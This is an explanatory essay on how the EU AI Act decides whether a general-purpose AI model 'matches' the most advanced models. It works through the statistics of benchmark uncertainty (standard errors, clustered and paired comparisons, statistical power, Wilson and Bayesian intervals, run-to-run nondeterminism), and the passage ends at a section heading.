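# Statistical uncertainty in deciding whether an AI model matches the frontier

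## The legal test and what a benchmark score can show

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently and which other companies can build into their own products. Providers of these models must, broadly, supply documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These extra duties apply to models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Developers and regulators measure capabilities largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

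Suppose that an established frontier model, the reference model, correctly answers 365 of the 500 questions on a benchmark, or 73%. A newcomer, the candidate model, answers 355, or 71%. Taken literally, these scores mean that the candidate falls short, but the gap is only ten questions, and another set of 500, equally hard and on the same subjects, might well have put the candidate ahead. A parity finding is a regulator's conclusion that a candidate matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Whether that finding is sound depends on what the law requires and on how much the regulator can infer from a score.

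### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so both the class of models and the kind of risk that the class exists to control depend on the comparison with the frontier.

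Capability is the basic criterion for classifying a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, a model meets this criterion if its capabilities are high-impact when assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The article does not list the tools.

Article 51(2) also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication). The reason, given in *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble, is that training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The approximation is crude, but a provider can calculate it in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI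 models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets these articles, ask providers to estimate the figure before the main training run begins. A provider cannot run a benchmark on a model before it exists, though it can forecast the result. A provider may contest the presumption but bears the burden of evidence.

The Commission can also designate a model under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, in light of criteria in an annex to the Act. Recital 111 mentions several of these criteria, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. A model with a very large user base could therefore qualify on its impact, without a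 close comparison of scores. But where the Commission relies on capabilities, "equivalent" raises the same difficulty as "match".

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If the Commission has designated a model under Article 52(4), the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class.

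Benchmark scores have a narrower role in this scheme than Article 51(1)(a) suggests. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify until further legislation sets benchmarks. The relevant compute is that of the original training or, for a company that modifies someone else's high-impact model, that of the modification. Article 52(1) is broader on its face, since it obliges a provider to notify whenever its model has high-impact capabilities, however the provider comes to know it. A provider who wants to rebut the presumption should submit the model's actual or forecast benchmark results, which the Commission will weigh along with how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. The typical dispute over two close scores will therefore involve a model already above 10^25 operations whose provider says it falls short of the frontier. In the less typical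 case, where a model reaches the frontier on less compute, it is up to the Commission to designate it.

The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines.

### What "recorded" leaves open

The Act gives no confidence level for a parity finding, no minimum number of test questions and no tolerance within which a slightly lower score would still count as a match, so a statistician could not carry out the comparison from the definition alone. The verb "match" is part of the problem because it has several defensible statistical meanings. The word "recorded" is also a problem because it affects what the regulator is supposed to compare.

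The legal test can be read as referring to measured scores. On this score reading, a capability is recorded once somebody has tested the model and written down the result. The reference model's 73% is then fixed, and the candidate either reaches it or does not. This reading is simple, and a provider can check its own position. Its weakness is that legal duties come to depend on which 500 questions the benchmark's makers happened to include. Someone must also decide which score counts when the developer and an outside tester have published different figures for the same model.

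Alternatively, the legal test could concern the models' underlying abilities, with the recorded scores serving as evidence of them. On this ability reading, the regulator knows neither the candidate's ability nor the reference model's and must infer from imperfect tests how the two compare, so uncertainty is part of the legal question from the start. A hybrid reading is also possible, because "recorded" in Article 3(64) grammatically applies only to the most advanced models. This reading would compare the candidate's underlying ability with the reference model's recorded score.

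The surrounding text favours the ability reading. Article 51(1)(a) treats benchmarks as means of evaluating capabilities, which would be odd wording if the score were the capability. Recital 111 says that benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality", and that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once the model is on the market. The second remark makes little sense if a model has no capabilities beyond its recorded scores. The Guidelines treat a model as belonging to the class from the moment it meets a condition of Article 51(1), and accept forecasts of scores as evidence about capabilities. These passages do not explain the word "recorded", which must have some effect in the definition. A modest reading is that it excludes speculation, so that the frontier consists of abilities for which somebody has evidence, and rumours about an unreleased model do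 not change it.

In paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time, as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and states that it does not take the definition to refer to a fixed level. This follows from defining the level by comparison. If the law set a fixed threshold, a regulator could study it carefully once and then apply it to every model. With a moving level, each parity finding needs a current reference model and is subject to the uncertainty in that model's scores as well as in the candidate's. Because the Commission asks whether a model is amongst the most advanced at the time of notification, the same score could support a parity finding one year and fail to support it the next.

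### The rules in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this part of it. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It rewrites the definition of a safety component in Article 3 and adds definitions of smaller companies, but it does not amend point 64 of that article or Articles 51 and 52. The Commission keeps its power under Article 51(3) to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that lets it adjust the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators without a new vote on the Act itself. Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act by objecting within three months. The consolidated text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 still has the threshold of 10^25 operations and lists no benchmark.

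In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update to which the Commission had not committed. Two months earlier, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had described an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. As training runs grow, a threshold that stays at 10^25 captures more models that are some way behind the leaders. Their providers have a reason to contest the presumption and will use benchmark scores to do so. A method for judging those scores has so far only been proposed, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI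 Models*, which derives a capability measure from a set of existing benchmarks.

It is less clear whether the Guidelines themselves changed in 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose AI rules as published on 18 July 2026. The Commission issued the known version on 18 July 2025, so the firm may have written the wrong year. A revision exactly one year later is possible but would be a coincidence. The paragraph numbers given here are from the 2025 version.

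The Commission has been able to act on its reading since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began, a year after the duties started to apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start the next day. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, can request information, demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures against risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office describes technical dialogue with providers as its preferred first tool, but its access power lets it run its own tests, so it need not rely on the scores that a provider chooses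 to submit.

### A score as an estimate

A benchmark is much like an exam. Its makers collect questions, set the correct answers or a procedure for judging the model's answers, put every question to the model, and report a summary, most often the percentage correct. The questions may be multiple choice, math problems with numerical answers, or faulty computer programs that the model has to repair so that they pass automatic checks.

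The resulting percentage is a point estimate, a single number that estimates a quantity nobody has observed. That quantity, sometimes called the true score, is the share of questions the model would get right if it faced every question of this kind that the makers could have asked. The benchmark includes only 500 of them. A model that would solve 72% of the whole pool will score slightly higher on some sets of 500 and slightly lower on others, only because the questions differ.

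The 500 questions matter to legislators only because they indicate how a model would do on others. When a regulator uses the score for that purpose, it is an estimate and has an error. The score reading of "recorded" treats the candidate's 355 correct answers as a count, not an estimate. That is right if only these 500 questions matter and the model would give the same answers on a second attempt, which language models often do not.

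The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the true score. For a percentage correct there is a simple formula. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the standard error is approximately

√( p × (1 − p) / n ).

The product p × (1 − p) reflects how much the results vary from question to question. It is largest when a model gets half the questions right and zero when it gets all or none. For the candidate model, p is 0.71 and n is 500, so the product is 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.206. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00041, and the square root of that is 0.020. The standard error is therefore about 2 percentage points, as large as the gap between the two models.

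A confidence interval is a range around the score, calculated from the standard error. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here about 4 points, so the candidate's interval runs from 67% to 75%. The reference model scored 73%, and its interval runs from roughly 69% to 77%. The "95%" describes the method. If one repeatedly drew fresh sets of questions and built an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true score. This does not mean that the true score has a 95% chance of lying between 67% and 75%, because any one interval either contains the true score or misses it, and assigning a probability to the true score itself would require further assumptions.

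If two models both had a true score of 72% and each answered its own set of 500 questions, their measured scores would differ by two points or more in about half of all comparisons. The scores in the example are therefore poor evidence that the candidate is worse. They are also poor evidence that it has caught up, because its interval extends down to 67%, and a model with a true score of 67% could be well behind.

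The formula is an approximation that fails for scores near 0% or 100%, so it is unreliable on tests where the best models answer almost every question correctly. If a model answers all 50 questions of a short benchmark correctly, 1 − p is zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true score were exactly 100%. But a model that gets about 6% of such questions wrong would still answer all 50 correctly about one time in twenty. A regulator comparing models with scores near 100% needs to use other intervals that statisticians have developed for such cases.

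### Errors that more questions do not cure

Everything so far concerns random error, which would vary if the measurement were repeated with fresh questions. Random error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. With 2,000 questions, the candidate's interval would be about 2 points either side of its score, and with 8,000 it would be about 1 point.

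Systematic error pushes a score in the same direction every time, so repeating the test does not remove it. The questions may have leaked into a model's training data, so that the model has partly memorized the answers and scores too high. The answer key may be wrong in places. Limits on time or tools may make the model perform worse than it can in ordinary use. More fundamentally, the benchmark may measure something other than the capability at issue, as when multiple-choice biology questions are used to measure the ability to help with laboratory work.

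Collecting more data can even make matters worse by making a wrong score look precise. If a model's true score is 73% but the grading program rejects one in twenty of its correct answers because of their formatting, the measured score will tend towards 69.4%. With 500 questions, a typical interval runs from about 65% to 73% and may still contain the true score. With 50,000 questions, almost no random error remains, and the interval runs from about 69% to 70%, which excludes the true score. The plus-or-minus figure that developers sometimes print beside a score normally covers only random error, so a narrow one doesn't show that the score is right.

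Some of this cancels out when two models are compared. If the grading program treats both models' answers equally badly, both scores fall by about the same amount and the gap between them stays roughly the same. Faults that affect only one model distort the gap. A formatting rule that fits the reference model's answers but not the candidate's can create a gap of several points between equally able models, and leaked questions in the candidate's training data can hide a real gap. Finding such a fault requires reading the graded answers or changing how the test is run, because adding questions of the same kind will only reproduce the wrong gap.

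## How many questions it takes to tell two models apart

How much a score can change with the choice of questions depends mostly on the number of questions. It also depends on how similar the questions are to one another and, when two models are compared, on whether both answered the same ones.

### The standard error of a percentage

Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If a model's true score is p, a question picked at random gives a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p. A 1 lies 1 − p above the average result, and a 0 lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

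p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p).

The variances of independent questions add, so the number of correct answers among n questions has a variance of n × p × (1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, so its variance is n² times smaller, or p × (1 − p) / n. The square root of this variance is the standard error given earlier.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this textbook reasoning to language models. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, supposes that the questions are random draws from an unseen and unlimited pool. For models with a true score of 80%, the formula gives these errors, in percentage points:

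| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval, either side | Smallest significant gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| 198 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 12,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The last column applies when the two models answered different sets of questions. The gap between their scores then includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √2, or about 1.4, times that of a single score. A gap is conventionally called statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero, which would happen about one time in twenty for two equally able models. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 questions, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, has 500. By this calculation, neither has enough questions to reliably distinguish two models that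 are two points apart.

Far fewer questions are needed when the models' scores are far apart. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing machine-checkable proofs that software meets its specifications, and published an interval with each result. With 849 tasks, the 95% interval is ±3.4 points at a score of 50% and ±1.6 points at 94%, as the formula predicts. Neighbouring models in the ranking differed by 13 to 33 points, so there was little doubt about their order. Disputes about parity with the frontier will mostly concern much smaller gaps.

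### Why related questions count for less

The variances add up only if the questions are independent, and on many benchmarks they aren't. A reading test typically has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of them wrong. A tenth question about the same passage therefore adds less information than a question about a new one.

Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, allow for this. For every two questions in the same group, one takes the distance of each result from the average score and multiplies the two distances. The product is positive if the model got both questions right or both wrong, and negative if it got only one of them right. The clustered standard error is

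√( SE² + (sum of these products) / n² ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum counts each pair of questions twice, once in each order. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary error remains. If a model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong, each group counts as a single question.

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary error was 0.44 points and the clustered one 1.34. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, an error three times as large means that the 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. Clustering raised the error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, but only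 from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test.

The loss of precision from grouping questions depends on the size of the groups and on how similar the results within a group are. Survey researchers' standard summary of this loss is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

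*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this formula against real results. One benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which contains variants of school math problems generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small math model's score varied from set to set. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 and makes the 100 problems equivalent to 13 independent ones.

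SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 software repositories. The correlation between tasks from the same repository was typically only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

A clustered error is unreliable when there are few groups. When Qiu took all 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single repository, resampling whole repositories produced intervals that never contained the true score, because one repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from models that other people have already tested. Ten earlier SWE-bench submissions were enough to predict, to within 3%, how much the spread would grow for a typical new submission, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. A regulator who keeps question-level results for earlier models could do the same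 for a candidate.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If the reference model and the candidate answer different questions, one of them may simply have had the easier set. A paired comparison removes this source of error. Both models answer the same questions, and the analyst subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question before averaging. Writing d for this difference, the standard error of the gap is

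√( variance of d / n ).

A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, contributes a difference of zero. An unusually hard question lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them alone, so the luck of the draw matters less. The same standard error also follows from the two models' own errors and the correlation r between their results:

√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ ).

In the earlier example, the reference model answers 365 of 500 questions correctly and the candidate answers 355. Suppose that both get 310 right and both get 90 wrong, that only the reference model gets another 55 right, and that only the candidate gets the remaining 45 right. The correlation between their results is then about 0.5. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 2-point gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the interval for the reference model's lead runs from −3.6 to +7.6 points.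 Pairing the results by question reduces the standard error to 2.0 points and narrows the interval to −1.9 to +5.9. Only the 100 questions on which the models disagree provide evidence of a difference, and they split 55 to 45. A fair coin tossed 100 times would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

At a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap, which has the same effect as doubling the number of questions. Miller gives the reduction as one third, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. In Miller's example, each model's results have a variance of 1/12, so the gap has a variance of 1/6 without pairing. Pairing should subtract twice the covariance, 2 × 1/24, which leaves 1/12, but Miller gets 1/9.

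A correlation of about 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question and found that on most benchmarks the paired variance of the gap is close to the variance of a single model's results, as it would be at that correlation. As a rule of thumb, then, the standard error of the gap between two models on the same test is roughly the standard error of one model's score. Wang gives the example of two models that solve about half the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The gap between them has to reach 11 points to be significant if the scores are treated as separate samples, but about 8 points in a paired comparison. Averaging many answers to each problem as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

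A paired comparison requires each model's result on every question, and developers often publish only percentages. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had only percentages when reanalysing the scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. Each would have been significant if tested alone, but ranking nine models implies 36 comparisons, so Chandrahas used a stricter threshold to allow for the greater chance of a false positive. With question-level results, some of the three might have met even that threshold. The AI Office can obtain these results for a candidate model by running its own tests, but a paired comparison also requires the reference model's results on the same questions.

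### The size of test needed to detect a gap

Whether a test is big enough is a question about its statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when there is one. To be significant, a measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Measured gaps scatter around the true gap, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only about half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, a common target, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. If v is the variance of the question-by-question difference and δ the true gap, this means that δ = 2.80 × √(v/n). Solving for the number of questions gives

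n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ², or about 7.85 × v / δ².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of questions needed. In the example where the disputed questions split 55 to 45, v is 0.20, and a 500-question test can reliably detect only gaps of 5.6 points or more. If the candidate were really two points behind, the test would show a significant difference about one time in six. The next table gives the number of independent questions needed for 80% power when both models score a little above 70%.

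| True gap | Same questions for both models | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 | 310 |
| 5 points | 630 | 1,260 |
| 3 points | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 1 point | 15,700 | 31,400 |

Miller calculates a lower figure of about 969 questions for a three-point gap, and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9; a variance of 1/12 would give about 727. Both figures apply when each question yields a precise partial score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, with no variation between repeated answers. When a model gives one answer per question, marked right or wrong, the variance is higher, and 1,000 questions are too few to detect a three-point gap reliably. If the questions come in groups, the required number must be multiplied by the design effect, calculated on the differences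 between the models' scores.

These are the numbers of questions needed to show that two models differ. If a test with low power finds no significant difference, the candidate may still be behind. Confirming a match takes a separate calculation.

### Small tests and scores near 100%

Many tests of advanced abilities are small because good questions are expensive to write. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research by showing them pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which one an experienced researcher had preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing correctly on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and the result is only just distinguishable from guessing. The estimate for human experts, 77%, comes from 85 pairs and has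 an interval of roughly 68% to 86%.

Even these intervals are approximate. Baig and colleagues point out that the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger. But each model's score averages its results over two versions of the prompt and both orders of the proposals, so it is somewhat steadier than a score based on 92 single answers.

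The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The approximation is poor when a test has few questions or the true score is near 0% or 100%, because possible scores are then spread unevenly around the true one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the intervals by simulation. They drew true scores at random between 0% and 100%, generated thousands of artificial tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, failed in a similar way.

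When a model's score is close to 100%, the usual formula can give an interval that extends past 100%. For a model that gets 48 of 50 questions right, the interval runs from 90.6% to 101.4%. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It includes every possible true score that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that a model with that true score would have. For 48 out of 50, this gives 86.5% to 98.9%. For 50 out of 50, where the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, the Wilson interval extends down to 93%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the normal curve. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

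Bayesian methods start from a prior, which states how plausible each true score was before the test, and update it with the results. If all true scores were equally plausible beforehand, S correct answers out of N give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. Given the prior, the true score has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which one cannot say of a confidence interval. The method also gives the probability that one model is better than another. In the example with 55 and 45 questions in dispute, the probability that the candidate is truly at least as good as the reference model is about 16%. A regulator may find this easier to use than a verdict of "not significant", but someone still has to decide how high the probability must be for a parity finding.

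Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model. For small tests with grouped questions or paired results, they recommend Bayesian intervals, since the alternatives they tried fell short there. One objection they consider is that the normal approximation is fine for large tests. They agree but say that nobody can know in advance how large is large enough, and that the better methods take almost no extra effort. The choice hardly matters for the candidate with 355 correct answers out of 500, where the Wilson and normal intervals differ by less than 0.2 points at either end. The other objection is that the prior is arbitrary. This is more serious in a dispute between a provider and the Commission, because each side could propose a prior that favours it. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior. When they simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak,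 which a flat prior does not anticipate, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones. A regulator could avoid most of the argument by fixing the prior before anyone runs the test.

### A sample of questions or the whole test

All these standard errors for the choice of questions treat a benchmark as a sample, which some researchers reject. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on using language models to select abstracts for reviews of the scientific literature, argues that if researchers know the correct decision for every abstract in a review, they have the complete population and "the concept of sampling error is meaningless". By the same reasoning, the only random error in the candidate's 71% is variation between repeated runs.

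The difference can be large. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes a benchmark on which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. The model scores 50% every time, but the sampling formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for 500 such problems. Ye also cites Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found that on coding tests where a model attempts each problem several times, an interval that pools all the attempts is about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should be for new problems.

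Both kinds of error are valid, but they apply to different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions that the test could have included. It evaluates 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two analysts could therefore analyze the same data correctly and still disagree on whether a candidate is behind.

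For most purposes, Wang favors treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a wider population. Only the specific questions matter in a driving theory test with a published list of questions, or when the questions are important open problems that people want solved. Otherwise, people use a benchmark to learn about an underlying ability, so the uncertainty has to include the error from the choice of questions. Even *LLM4SCREENLIT* says confidence intervals are useful for judging whether one model generally performs better than another.

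Under the AI Act, whether to treat the test questions as fixed or as a sample from a wider population depends largely on how one reads "recorded". If the word refers to scores, the questions are fixed, and the candidate falls short unless repeated runs could reverse the order of the two models. The surrounding text of the Act favours reading it as ability, which means treating the questions as a sample. The same results then don't settle whether the candidate matches the frontier, because the paired interval for the gap includes zero.

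The main objection to treating the questions as a sample is that nobody drew them at random. Benchmark makers write questions, select them for difficulty and discard those that existing models answer easily. Miller's pool is openly hypothetical, and a standard error based on it describes a random draw that never happened. This criticism is fair, but it gives a regulator little reason to ignore the error. If the questions are unrepresentative, a score on them is weaker evidence of a model's general ability, and the sampling error covers only part of the uncertainty.

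The formula can also overstate uncertainty. When test makers keep the mix of subjects and difficulty levels constant, new versions of a test differ less than random draws would. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qiu found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time with the mix fixed. Keller and colleagues propose statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. These statistical models can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require further assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

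The Commission could make the fixed-test reading correct by adopting a delegated act that makes the score on a named benchmark the criterion. The benchmark's questions would then be the whole test, so the error from choosing them would no longer affect the parity finding. But providers would know which questions decide their legal status and could train a model to do well or badly on them. The score would then be a poor measure of the capabilities that the Act is meant to regulate.

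## Why the same model scores differently on the same test

A candidate model that answers 355 questions correctly on a 500-question benchmark may answer 349 or 362 correctly if it takes the same benchmark again under the same settings. This run-to-run variance is the only part of the random error that a tester can reduce without writing new questions.

### Where the differences come from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favor the more probable tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable one.

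The effect is largest on short tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine small reasoning models three math tests 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random picks. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on contests of 30 and 40 questions. The upper figure is probably the gap between the lowest and highest runs, because if a model's answers to 30 questions vary independently, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, the value for tossing a coin on each question. Even 5 points is more than one question is worth on these contests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

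Averages of several runs can still be noisy. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model averaged 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% in three batches of eight runs on a 2025 math contest.

Rounding can also change a model's answers, even when the model makes no random picks. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the total of a long list can depend slightly on the order in which they add it up. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this is the main reason commercial services give different answers to identical requests at temperature 0. The lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for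 the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab changed the code so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

A rounding error changes which token a model picks only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but this happens many times in a long chain of reasoning. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question math contest had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 combinations. On a set of 500 math problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, which need much less rounding, the variation on the contest disappeared.

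The effect doesn't require batching either. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers diverged even when every request was sent alone, one after another, because the server sometimes reused stored calculations from an earlier request that began the same way.

Small differences have more time to grow when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as file search. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same model, at temperature 0, to add a feature to the web framework Django. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. Across the whole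 experiment, attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

That experiment made 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, running the full set of 500 ten times for each combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. For each combination, the standard deviation between runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. A two-point gap between two models tested once each could therefore come from this variation alone.

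Most of the variation between runs comes from borderline tasks, which a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent ran 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score was still fairly steady, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out.

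### What repeated runs can reduce

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. Two quantities then determine how noisy the score is:

- B, the between-question variance, is the variance of pᵢ across the pool of possible questions. It is large if the model finds some questions easy and others nearly impossible.
- W, the within-question variance, is the average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ). It is large if the model often succeeds on one attempt at a question and fails on the next.

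If a tester puts n questions to the model K times each and averages all the results, the variance of the score is

(B + W/K) / n.

Repeating the test shrinks only the second term, so B/n remains even with unlimited runs. Only more questions can reduce it. With a single run, B + W equals p × (1 − p), so the ordinary standard error already includes run-to-run variance, and adding it again would count it twice.

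Miller illustrates this with a test on which the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and six runs reduce it by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

When two models answer the same questions, B for the gap between them is the variance of the difference between their chances of success, and each model adds its own W/K term. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, the length of GPQA-Diamond, taking B as 1/9 and each model's W as 1/6. With one run per model, the variance per question is 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 0.44, and the standard error of the gap is 4.7 points. The smallest gap the test can detect 80% of the time is 2.80 standard errors, or 13.2 points. Ten runs per model reduce the variance per question to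 0.14 and the detectable gap to 7.5 points.

The 1/9 should be 1/12, because it comes from the arithmetic slip in Miller's treatment of paired comparisons. With that correction, the detectable gaps are 12.8 and 6.8 points, so repetition helps slightly more than Miller calculated. Even unlimited runs would lower the detectable gap only to 5.7 points. A tester could reach 6.8 points with a single run on about 700 questions, which takes far fewer answers than ten runs on 198, so repetition is worthwhile mainly when good questions are expensive.

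### How much repetition helped on a real test

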